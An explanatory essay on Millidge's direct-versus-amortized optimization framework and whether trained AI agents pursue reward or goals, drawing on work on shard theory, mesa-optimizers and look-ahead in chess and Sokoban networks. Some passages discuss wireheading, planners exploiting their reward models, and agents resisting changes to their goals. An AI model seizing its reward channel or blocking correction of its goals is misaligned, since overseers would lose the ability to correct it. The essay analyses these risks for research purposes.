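# Beren Millidge on direct and amortized optimization and whether AI systems are goal-directed

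## What direct and amortized optimization are

A long-running question in AI safety is whether a trained system pursues a goal or repeats what worked before. A chess program that searches through possible continuations before each move seems to pursue a win, while a language model that finishes an email in the usual phrases seems to repeat patterns from its training. The answer matters because a system that works out how to reach its goal each time may act in ways nobody has seen from it, whereas one that repeats learned behaviour should mostly act as it has before.

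Beren Millidge proposed a vocabulary for this question in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, posted on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 2 December 2022. A first version, *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, had appeared on Millidge's blog on 25 September 2022. Millidge had a research background in machine learning and computational neuroscience, worked at the time for the AI safety company Conjecture, and later moved to the AI developer Zyphra.

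In Millidge's terms, direct optimization solves each new problem by searching the options and scoring them against an objective. Amortized optimization learns from many cases a function that maps problems straight to answers, so each new answer takes little computation. Millidge thinks people in AI safety have mostly imagined powerful direct optimizers, while almost all machine learning systems built in practice are amortized. He suspects that amortized systems are a good deal safer.

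### The definitions in symbols

Let x stand for a problem, such as a position on a game board, and let A be the set of available answers. The objective here is a loss L(x, y), a number that measures how bad the answer y is for the problem x. A direct optimizer computes

y⋆(x) = argmin over y in A of L(x, y)

where "argmin" means the y at which L is smallest. (With a reward in place of a loss, one looks for the largest value; flipping the sign turns one task into the other.) The search starts again from nothing for every new x. In any problem of interesting size it is also only approximate, and more computing time makes it better.

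An amortized optimizer has a function f(x; φ), usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters φ. In the simplest case the designers begin with a dataset D of problems and their known solutions, and choose

φ⋆ = argmin over φ of the average, over pairs (x, y⋆) in D, of ℓ(y⋆, f(x; φ))

where ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from the known solution. The answer to a new problem is then f(x; φ⋆), which takes a single forward pass, one run of the input through the network. There is still an argmin here, but it ranges over parameters and it happened earlier, during training.

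The original loss L does not appear in f(x; φ⋆) at all. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, makes this the definition of a "fully amortized" model: it maps the problem to a solution and has no access to the objective. Much of Millidge's case rests on this. If nothing consults the objective when the system acts, it is at least misleading to say that the system is trying to optimize it. (The exception would be a network that has learned to run a search of its own internally, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer.)

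The word "amortized" comes from finance, where amortizing a cost means spreading it out. According to Amos, researchers in variational inference adopted the word around 2013 and 2014. They needed to approximate a posterior, the probability distribution over answers after taking the data into account, and solving for it separately for every data point was slow. A network trained to output the solution was much faster. In one of Amos's examples, with a model trained on images of handwritten digits, the network takes 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Amos gives the speed-up as 25,000-fold, though the rounded times imply 20,000.

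Readers who go to Millidge's post will find other formulas, and these need some repair. The one for direct optimization is

θ⋆(direct) = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here θ is an unknown quantity, q is an approximate distribution over it, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. But KL compares q and p across all values of θ at once, so no particular θ remains to minimise over. What one can vary is the shape of q. Calling the parameters that set this shape ψ, the formula should read

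ψ⋆(x) = argmin over ψ of KL[q(θ; ψ) ‖ p(θ | x)]

The post uses θ for both things. A commenter pointed to the confusion and also objected to the joint distribution p(x, θ), where one would expect the posterior p(θ | x). That second objection does no damage. Since p(x, θ) = p(θ | x) p(x), the two versions differ only by a constant:

KL[q(θ; ψ) ‖ p(x, θ)] = KL[q(θ; ψ) ‖ p(θ | x)] − log p(x)

The data point x is fixed, so log p(x) does not depend on ψ, and the same ψ minimises both sides. The post's formula for amortized optimization has a simpler fault. It minimises over φ, so the result should be labelled φ⋆, not θ⋆. To estimate the unknown, one must then feed x into f(x; φ⋆). The blog version also has argmax in both places, which would select the worst answers. None of this affects Millidge's argument, and the cleaner formulas above are close to the commenter's own proposal.

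A more substantial point concerns the dataset. Millidge describes getting hold of solutions as the key difficulty of amortization, and notes that reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and nobody knows the best action in advance, has to get round it. One way is the Bellman update, which adjusts the agent's estimate of future reward towards the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next state. Amos treats the general case. The designers can skip the solutions and train the function on the objective itself:

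φ⋆ = argmin over φ of the average, over problems x, of L(x, f(x; φ))

Training on known solutions penalises two equally distant errors equally, even if one is harmless and the other ruinous, and it works badly when a problem has several right answers. Training on the objective can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Both methods produce a function that answers without evaluating L. An agent can therefore learn all its behaviour from a reward function and never compute a reward when it acts.

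### A worked example

Suppose a delivery company wants a route for each job. The driver passes five junctions and can turn left, go straight or turn right at each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible plans. The problem x is the street map with the current traffic, and L(x, y) is the travel time of plan y. A direct optimizer scores all 243 plans for every job and picks the fastest.

To amortize, the company solves 10,000 past jobs with the same search, which takes 2.43 million evaluations. It then trains a network on the solutions to produce a route from a map. If a forward pass takes as much compute as one evaluation, the network saves 242 evaluations on each new job. Dividing 2,430,000 by 242 gives a little over 10,041, so the savings first exceed the initial evaluations at the 10,042nd new job. This ignores the compute needed to train the network, which may be large in real cases, so the true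 break-even point comes later.

The saving in computation is far larger for longer routes. With ten junctions there are 59,049 plans, and with twenty about 3.5 billion, while the computation needed for a forward pass hardly changes. The computation needed to produce the training set by search grows just as fast as the number of plans, which is one reason to train on the objective directly or on examples that people have already produced.

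Now the company wants the quietest route instead of the fastest. The planner needs only a new L, and it finds the quietest route with its next 243 evaluations. The network keeps producing fast routes, because its parameters summarize the answers that were right under the old objective and its forward pass doesn't use the new one. To change the network's behaviour, the company has to retrain it, which takes another 2.43 million evaluations if the company builds the dataset as before.

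The company could have avoided this problem by training the network on many different objectives, with a description of the objective included in x. The network could then follow new instructions as long as the new objective resembled those in training. Language models work roughly this way, since users tell them what to do in the prompt. So a system can respond flexibly to stated goals and still be amortized.

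Amortization also loses some accuracy. Marino, Piché and colleagues point out in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a network that maps situations directly to actions can choose worse actions than optimizing for each situation would find. Reddy, Guerrero and Mitra (2022) report in *Search for Concepts* that, in computer vision, direct optimization found correct decompositions that amortized methods missed, generalized better and typically needed less data. Millidge uses chess to illustrate the difference in data requirements. A search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

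### Planners and learned policies

Reinforcement learning has long had a version of this distinction, between model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods use rewarded experience to learn either a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on observations, or a value function, which estimates future reward. Model-based methods plan with a model of the environment. Millidge classifies model-free learning as amortized and model-based planning as direct.

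AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, is the pure case of a direct optimizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI and its environment as taking turns. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each action depends on the whole history so far. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it was for years the standard picture of a very intelligent machine, and Millidge has it in mind when describing the classical worries about AI.

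Real planners fall far short of that. Millidge observes that planning does extremely well in narrow, known domains such as board games, but struggles when there are very many possible actions, chance plays a large part, or the agent sees only part of the situation. Continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, are also difficult because there is no list of options to branch on. In 2022 Millidge thought the gap was closing.

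The two pairs of terms match only loosely. Amos illustrates amortized control with a simulated humanoid whose policy came from a *model-based* method. The model helped to train the policy, which then acts without planning. There are also exceptions in the other direction. Amos (2025), in *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology*, presents a policy as the answer to a small maximisation in each state, which is to find the action with the highest learned value. An agent with only a few actions can compare those values directly, which is a one-step search against a learned estimate. For reasons like these, it seems better to treat the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum, as *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of the post, does.

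### AlphaGo and the hybrids

The best-known systems with a planner inside combine direct and amortized optimization, because searching through every option is impractical in games like Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10 to the power of 170, with roughly 250 moves available at each turn. Looking only five moves ahead would mean scoring nearly a trillion sequences.

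Monte Carlo tree search avoids this by growing the tree of possible moves unevenly. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds that position to the tree, estimates how good it is, and passes the estimate back up to every move on the path. Then it starts again from the current position. Older Go programs estimated positions by playing the game out at random, and they reached only good amateur strength.

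AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, put learned functions into the search. A policy network rates the moves in a position, and a value network estimates who is going to win. In the version of the search that the survey describes, the program goes down the tree by choosing the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

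where Q is the average value found so far for move a in position s, P is the policy network's rating of the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. A move that the network rates highly gets attention early. As N grows the bonus shrinks, and the move has to justify itself by its results. The amortized part thus tells the search where to look, and saves it from having to play each line to the end.

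In AlphaGo's successors, training the network also relies on the search results. The original AlphaGo's networks learned instead from 30 million positions from human games and from games between policy networks (*AI in Human-computer Gaming*, 2021). AlphaGo Zero uses no human games. It has a single network, which starts with random parameters and has one output for the policy and another for the value. The program plays against itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search usually chooses moves better than the network's first guess does, and the number of visits to each move records that choice. Training then pushes the policy output towards the visit counts and the value output towards the actual result of the game. The next round of searches starts from a better guess, and so produces better targets. *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (2022) describes the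 search as computing "a better policy, then the network is trained to return" it.

The direct optimizer supplies the solutions y⋆ in the dataset, and the amortized optimizer makes the direct one computationally feasible. Millidge describes AlphaGo as having a core of direct optimization, which is fair for the program as it plays. With the search switched off, the same network could still play Go, but as a purely amortized optimizer. Which kind of optimizer AlphaGo is therefore depends on which parts are running.

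### With unlimited computing power

The forum version of the post includes a thought experiment, missing from the blog version, in which both kinds of optimizer have infinite computing power. The direct optimizer finds the best solution. Millidge says the amortized optimizer finds the Bayes-optimal posterior over solutions given its data, meaning the distribution over answers that the training set justifies.

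Suppose human drivers supplied the routes in the delivery example, and 70% of them turned left at a junction where turning right is faster. The planner still turns right, while the network learns the exact 70% rate at which drivers turn left. Millidge gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training text contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might say, so a better approximation to that text produces better imitations of the guesses.

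One commenter doubted that the limit describes what would happen. Someone training an agent with reinforcement learning would use extra computing power to gather more experience rather than to keep fitting a fixed dataset more exactly. With enough exploration, the data would come to include whatever solutions a direct optimizer could find, including unwanted ones, and the amortized agent would learn to produce these too.

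This objection seems right, and the formulas support it. If the designers train on the objective itself, and f is flexible enough to represent any function, then the average of L(x, f(x; φ)) is smallest when f returns the best y for every x that training covers. This is y⋆(x), which the direct optimizer also computes. Training on solutions that are already optimal gives the same result. So the two limits differ only where the training answers are imperfect or the new problem lies outside the range of the training problems. Both conditions hold for a language model trained purely on human writing, which is the case Millidge's limit fits best. They hold much less well for a system like AlphaGo Zero, whose training answers improve as the program does.

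### People as hybrids

Millidge argues that people use both direct and amortized optimization, and draws on work in cognitive science that uses the terms model-free and model-based. People respond almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar, or when they are tired or busy with several things at once. They can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have energy to spare. For example, someone driving to work barely thinks about the turns, but will stop and think if a bridge on the route is closed. A commenter compared this with the fast and slow thinking in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

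Millidge thinks that people, unlike AlphaGo, can shift between the two modes as a task demands. The machine hybrids of 2022 used amortization in fixed places, such as proposing moves or estimating values. Millidge expected near-term general AI to be a hybrid as well, and to rely mostly on amortization because it saves so much computation, but was "still highly uncertain" about this.

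## Millidge's case that trained agents do not pursue reward or a fixed goal

Millidge thinks that planners pursue reward but that agents trained with model-free methods do not. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, which can suggest that any trained agent pursues it. A capable agent that did so might take over the device that delivers its reward and ignore its task, which AI safety researchers call wireheading.

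### What reward does during training

REINFORCE, one of the oldest model-free methods, shows why. Let π(a | s; φ) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The agent acts and receives a reward r, and training then adjusts the parameters:

φ ← φ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s; φ)

The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in φ that makes the action more probable, and α sets the step size. The reward only scales this change, so a larger reward produces a larger increase in the probability of the action the agent has just taken. Once training stops, the agent draws its actions from π, which need not compute r.

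A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a minimal case in which a network without any input chooses between two levers and only the left one gives a reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a parameter φ makes the network choose left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), and that the reward r and the learning rate α are both 1. At φ = 0 the probability is 50%. One rewarded pull on the left lever raises it to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. After long training the network almost always pulls left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward, whereas a planner with a correct model of the levers would switch at once.

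Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument a few months before Millidge in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens that processing. If the robot later discovers the button, its training has given it no motive to press it. To the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy, but they assume very thorough exploration, and a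 real robot that tried every action once would soon break itself.

Turner and Millidge make slightly different claims. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward, whatever happens inside it. Millidge's claim is about what the agent computes. A robot that had often earned reward by pressing its own button would press it from habit, which would make it amortized in Millidge's sense and a reward optimizer in Turner's. Neither argument shows that trained agents have no goals. A robot that works out clever ways to get trash into cans has a goal other than reward.

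The commenter's lever example also shows a limit of the argument. Suppose the network has a memory, receives the history of its own rewards as input, and trains while the payout occasionally switches between levers. Even with all its parameters frozen, it then pulls the wrong lever about five times after a switch before changing to the other. The training method is still model-free, but the network now responds to reward as it acts. So "reward only updates the policy" is true of the training algorithm but may be false of the trained network. Turner has also since conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

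### Shard theory and Yudkowsky's picture

Millidge uses the distinction to sort out an older disagreement. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes a theory by Quintin Pope and Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. They describe human values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Over time these become a lasting inclination towards friendship in similar situations. In a 2026 talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx set out two demands that are in tension: reward should be simple enough to match innate signals, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. Shard theory gives up the second demand.

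Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much early thinking about AI risk, pictured what Millidge describes as a direct optimizer of unbounded power. Designers can control only the reward function of such a machine, so they have to get it exactly right. With an amortized agent, the training data matters too, and Millidge thinks designers might be able to instil a fuzzy notion of human values that no one could write down as a formula. On this reading, the two camps are describing different machines, and much of their dispute is about which one developers will build.

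In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Millidge points out that amortization explains why an agent repeats rewarded behaviour, but not why that behaviour should divide into separate, competing shards. Training would have to produce loosely connected subnetworks, each responsible for some behaviour, but it might equally produce one tangled circuit in which every reward shifts everything a little. The evidence in 2022 was mixed. Researchers had found fairly independent circuits in language models but tightly intertwined ones in the image network Inception V1, and hardly anyone had looked inside large reward-trained policies. A commenter added that shards may sometimes compete for control of a small internal optimizer, which then finds the output they jointly rate highest. Such an agent would contain direct optimization, so it would fit less cleanly into Millidge's classification.

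### The exchange with Turner

In March 2024, Turner (2024) attacked the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, an assumption Turner found in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Millidge agreed with much of the post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and argued that a model-free method maximises reward only in the sense that a language model minimises its prediction error. The network learns rules of thumb that score well and does not reason about the score. But AIXI and tree search do maximise reward directly, and AlphaGo-style programs include a direct optimiser guided by learned heuristics. Millidge expected AI systems to evolve in this direction and thought that this, more than scaling up purely generative models, was "where most of the danger lies".

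Turner accepted the theoretical point about AIXI but saw little practical relevance in it, because AIXI uses computing power inefficiently. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was still very strong without its tree search. Turner would call a planning agent "reward-driven" only if most of its optimization came from the search rather than from the learned evaluation of positions. Turner wrote that direct optimization had not worked at scale and asked why Millidge expected this to change.

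The pseudonymous writer Gwern challenged Turner more forcefully on AlphaZero. Gwern argued that with enough search, the program reaches the ends of games and scores them by the true result, so errors in the learned evaluation no longer matter. Gwern called the network a cache for the search and saw no reason to think that adding a cache changes what a program computes. Tree-search programs in Go, for instance, give up territory when they are ahead because they count wins, not margins of victory.

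Gwern is right about the limit, but this settles less than it seems to, because a real search stops long before the end of most games and compares the network's estimated scores for the positions it has reached. In Go, reward and victory are also the same thing, so the programs' play cannot show which of them the search is aimed at. The answer may not matter much for Millidge's purposes, since the safety of a program that searches hard for moves with a high learned score depends on what that score tracks, whether or not one calls it reward.

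Another critic, in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, thought Bostrom was writing about a system that keeps learning while it acts and maximises long-term consequences, and that Turner had missed this. Training often falls short of the reward-maximising policy, but the critic argued that if a system would be unsafe when training works perfectly, we should not rely on the imperfections to make it safe. That is a good reply to anyone reassured by present training methods, although it doesn't show that current networks compute reward.

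### Why planners must learn what to value

In an essay of November 2022, Millidge argued that even planners cannot have the fixed, built-in goal that people usually imagine. The essay argued against the "wrapper mind", a term that *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) used for an agent whose intelligence serves one goal that its own thinking can never revise. Millidge describes this agent as running a loop in which it updates its picture of the world, generates possible plans, simulates where each one leads, scores the outcomes with a utility function, and carries out the best plan. A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, and Millidge treats it as interchangeable with a reward function. The design needs what Millidge calls a utility oracle, a function present from the beginning that gives a consistent score to any state. Millidge's example of a wrapper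 mind is AIXI, but a commenter objected that AIXI has no such function because it receives rewards from outside and learns to predict them.

Millidge tries to write an oracle for the standard example of a paperclip-maximising machine, to show how hard one would be to build. One option is to score the machine's observations. The designers would then have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through its sensors. Paperclips out of view would not count, so the machine would score highest by watching the paperclips it has and never looking away to make more. Any new or improved sensor would also change the inputs and break the scoring function.

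The other option is to score the agent's internal estimate of the world, which can include paperclips it isn't looking at. But as the agent learns, it changes how it represents the world, and a fixed function written for the old representation would give wrong scores for the new one. Even if the representation eventually stopped changing, the designers would need to know in advance how a superintelligence would represent paperclips.

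Millidge concludes that a planner in the open world must learn its reward function from examples, as a reward model. Board games are the exception, because their rules never change and a win is easy to define. Millidge admits that this is not a proof. The argument seems strong against a goal specified exactly in advance, such as a formula written by hand, but weaker against fixed goals in general. Developers could train a reward model, freeze it, and attach it to a planner, and the result would still be a wrapper mind, with a learned goal instead of a handwritten one. A commenter made much the same point, adding that such a system might be somewhat less efficient.

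Millidge stresses that this argument is also separate from the one about amortization. Planners and model-free learners may both need a reward model. Planners depend on it more because they have to score every hypothetical future they consider, while model-free learners need scores only for what actually happens.

Millidge sees advantages in learned goals. Developers could correct a reward model after deployment by giving it more data. The reward model should also generalize about as well as the agent's other abilities, since similar networks learn both. In a later comment, Millidge suggested that the reward model could use concepts from the agent's own model of the world, which would let it represent any goal people can express in ordinary language.

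Later correction may be difficult because, as Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection*, most goals give an agent a reason to prevent changes to those goals, and an agent that updates its values while operating has ample opportunity to interfere. Armstrong's analysis assumes agents that maximise expected utility, so it applies most directly to the planners that Millidge's argument is about.

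### When the planner exploits its reward model

Millidge admits other drawbacks. A reward model may generalize wrongly from its limited examples. If it keeps learning, it may drift as the agent has new experiences. An agent that starts out badly may learn that everything is bad and stop trying anything new. The most serious problem is that planning works as an adversarial attack on the agent's own reward model. The planner searches for plans with high predicted reward, and it is often easier to find a strange plan that the model overrates than one that solves the task.

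The delivery planner with its 243 routes can show how strong this effect is. Suppose that 240 routes are equally fast, and that a learned model predicts their travel times with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one minute. The other three routes cross a street market and take five minutes longer. The model was not trained on any routes like these, so its errors there have a standard deviation of ten minutes. A planner that picks the route with the lowest predicted time will choose a market route about half the time, even though only about 1% of the routes cross the market.

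Millidge expects such failures to limit the danger. He argues that a planner that exploits its reward model will take incoherent actions, "overfitted to noise in the reward model", rather than pursue a coherent alien goal. A commenter disagreed, arguing that optimal decisions are coherent with respect to any utility function, however odd, so the agent would presumably keep pursuing a bizarre goal effectively. For example, an agent that cares only about its sensor readings would be perfectly stable. The commenter allowed that some functions might be so discontinuous that the agent's behaviour breaks down.

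Whether Millidge or the commenter is right depends on how stable the model's errors are. If the model underestimates travel times through the market every day, the vans will cross the market every day, and the planner will handle the rest of the job competently. If the error changes sign with each small change in the traffic data, the vans will take a different odd route each time, which is closer to what Millidge predicts. A poor world model would also make plans fail. But Millidge does not show that the errors must be erratic, and a search that finds one large, stable error can exploit it repeatedly. The commenter therefore has the stronger argument, at least for a frozen reward model.

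As a remedy, Millidge suggests that the agent learn how uncertain its reward model is and act cautiously where it is unsure. In the example, adding one standard deviation to each predicted time cuts the share of market routes from about half to 13%. But the planner must first learn that its errors are larger in the market, which may be hard without data from there.

The same reasoning bears on coherence arguments. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists these among the usual reasons to expect that somewhat goal-directed systems will become more so. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post which denies that the theorems exist, carefully states what they are supposed to show, which is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. Suppose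 an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with C, it pays a pound to swap for B, another for A, and another to get C back, so it ends with what it had at the start and three pounds less.

Millidge replies that consistency takes computation. The number of situations to keep consistent grows almost exponentially with the complexity of the world, and finding a profitable cycle of trades in a complicated set of preferences also takes a lot of computation. An agent can also protect itself easily by refusing to trade with anyone it keeps losing to. This is a good reason to doubt that real agents will be perfectly coherent, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay as incoherent as they are, since more computing power would make consistency easier to achieve. The argument also offers no protection against a planner with a frozen reward model. Such a planner ranks all plans by a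 single number, so its preferences cannot be circular, even if the number measures the wrong thing.

### The cost of interchangeable goals

In a wrapper mind, goals and abilities are also separate parts. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that this separation has a drawback. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Millidge distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to give a running AI any goal, and his argument is about running AIs.

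A pure planner comes close to this ideal, because one can replace its world model, search procedure or reward function without changing the others. An amortized policy doesn't have these separate parts, so the delivery network needed retraining before it could find quiet routes.

Even the delivery planner could switch to quiet routes only if someone had kept noise levels for every street. An agent that learns purely from rewards for speed has no use for that information and will tend not to keep it. To be fully flexible, an agent must store knowledge that might matter for some possible goal and give up shortcuts that work for its present one. Millidge therefore sees complete separation as one end of a trade-off, not as the default, and expects different systems to fall at different points between the two ends.

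Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and Millidge agreed to look for another name, suggesting "well factoredness". The objection matters for safety because an agent with a harmful goal built into its habits is just as harmful if that goal is hard to replace, and developers who wanted to correct it would face the same difficulty.

Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, also complicate this account because they can follow goals stated in a prompt. One commenter thought they could follow almost any goal that a person in their training data might plausibly have. Another concluded from Millidge's argument that if agents most easily pursue goals that fit their training, then friendly conversation comes easily to a chatbot, and seeking power comes easily to an agent trained to win long strategic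 games. Millidge expects developers to eventually build agents that pursue long-term consequences, but only where the task needs them, because planning over long horizons takes more computation and makes it harder to learn which actions led to success.

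## Where search can enter a trained system

Millidge's account of trained agents assumes that training has not built a planner inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already raised the possibility that it could. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training fits this definition because it searches through parameters. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. In the paper's example, which resembles Turner's red goal, an agent trained in mazes where every door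 is red may end up searching for red things and walk past a blue door.

One commenter on Millidge's post thought that a mesa-optimizer sounded almost exactly like a direct optimizer. But a mesa-optimizer is specifically a direct optimizer whose search arises in training, without anyone designing it. Programmers wrote AlphaGo's tree search, so AlphaGo is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. The same is true of TreeQN, an agent that runs a tree search over its own learned representation of the environment whenever it estimates the value of an action. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN as an optimizer by design, and suggest that ordinary training might produce a similar algorithm.

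Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because the person who designed it did the searching.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction in the 2019 post *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can evaluate many options before choosing one, like a program that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation. A control process has only one run and must adjust as events unfold, like a guided missile. Another commenter on Millidge's post saw current machine learning systems as mostly controllers, and worried that developers would eventually learn to build models that do more optimizing themselves. Demski's distinction doesn't quite match Millidge's, though. A thermostat is a controller, but making one involves no amortized optimization, and a robot that simulates several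 plans before each step is both a controller and a direct optimizer.

### Inside one forward pass

In 2022 Millidge thought that a powerful mesa-optimizer would be hard to fit inside a single forward pass. Direct optimizers usually need many iterations, and tree search also has to branch, but the networks of the time ran once through a fixed number of layers. Millidge was uncertain about this and thought that larger networks or new architectures might make it easier. Language models were already a possible exception, because they could learn to solve new linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally.

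One commenter replied that the supposed need for recurrence comes from graph search, which is only one familiar kind of algorithm, and that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires in general. They also thought that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that something close to search probably happens inside them. Another commenter answered that a network trained on so much text could have learned heuristics that together produce goal-directed behaviour without search. The second commenter is right, for the same reason as with the bottle cap, so only evidence from inside the networks can show whether they search.

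Theory now favours the critics on the question of fixed depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that carries out a depth-first search of a graph. With k layers it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Each added layer nearly doubles the range. Gradient-based training can find this solution, but the proof assumes carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning. The result shows that a network with a fixed number of layers can search many steps ahead, but not that existing language models do so.

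### Chess

Chess is a good place to look for search because strong play seems to need calculation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) amortized Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time. They had it estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 8,864 days to compute one at a time. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates.

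The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with tree search (95.6%). Memorization cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

The system still does what amounts to a one-step search, because the network scores each legal move separately and ordinary code then picks the highest score. A variant that outputs a move directly did worse on puzzles (65.7% against 83.3% in tests with a small network), although Ruoss and colleagues found that this was largely because it had fewer training examples. The system had no plan to stick to, so when several moves were all winning easily and got the same top score, it could switch back and forth between different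 ways of winning without finishing the game. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move in such positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, normally uses a network inside a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, on 22,500 hard puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. As the network processed a puzzle, they replaced its internal state at one square with the state from a slightly altered position. If this changed the output a lot, the network must have been using the information stored at that square.

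The network's internal state at the square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Replacing it had, on average, as large an effect as cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. A simple classifier could also identify that square from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

This is good evidence of anticipation, but Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which it would have to do to count as searching. Later work partly addresses this. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and about more than one line of play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*,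 Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network. They identified the hundred internal features that mattered most for each of its top two moves, and the two sets overlapped by only 7% on average.

The network seems to work on several moves in parallel. But it computes each move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends, which would encourage separate features anyway. None of these experiments shows that it judges the resulting positions against a common objective. Some of its errors are also unlike those of a search. In one position that Lin and colleagues describe, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a seemingly irrelevant white pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. A search one move deep would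 have found the checkmate in both positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) similarly argues that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead.

### Sokoban

The best evidence of a mesa-optimizer comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by a model-free method. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal state whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction.

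Together, these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a route changed when it turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps.

To test whether the plans guide the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They altered the agent's internal state to mark the short route as unused and to favour the first step of the long one. Making these changes in the last layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

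In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Parts of its internal state hold the planned direction of movement for each square. The network extends planned paths a few squares at a time, and an obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

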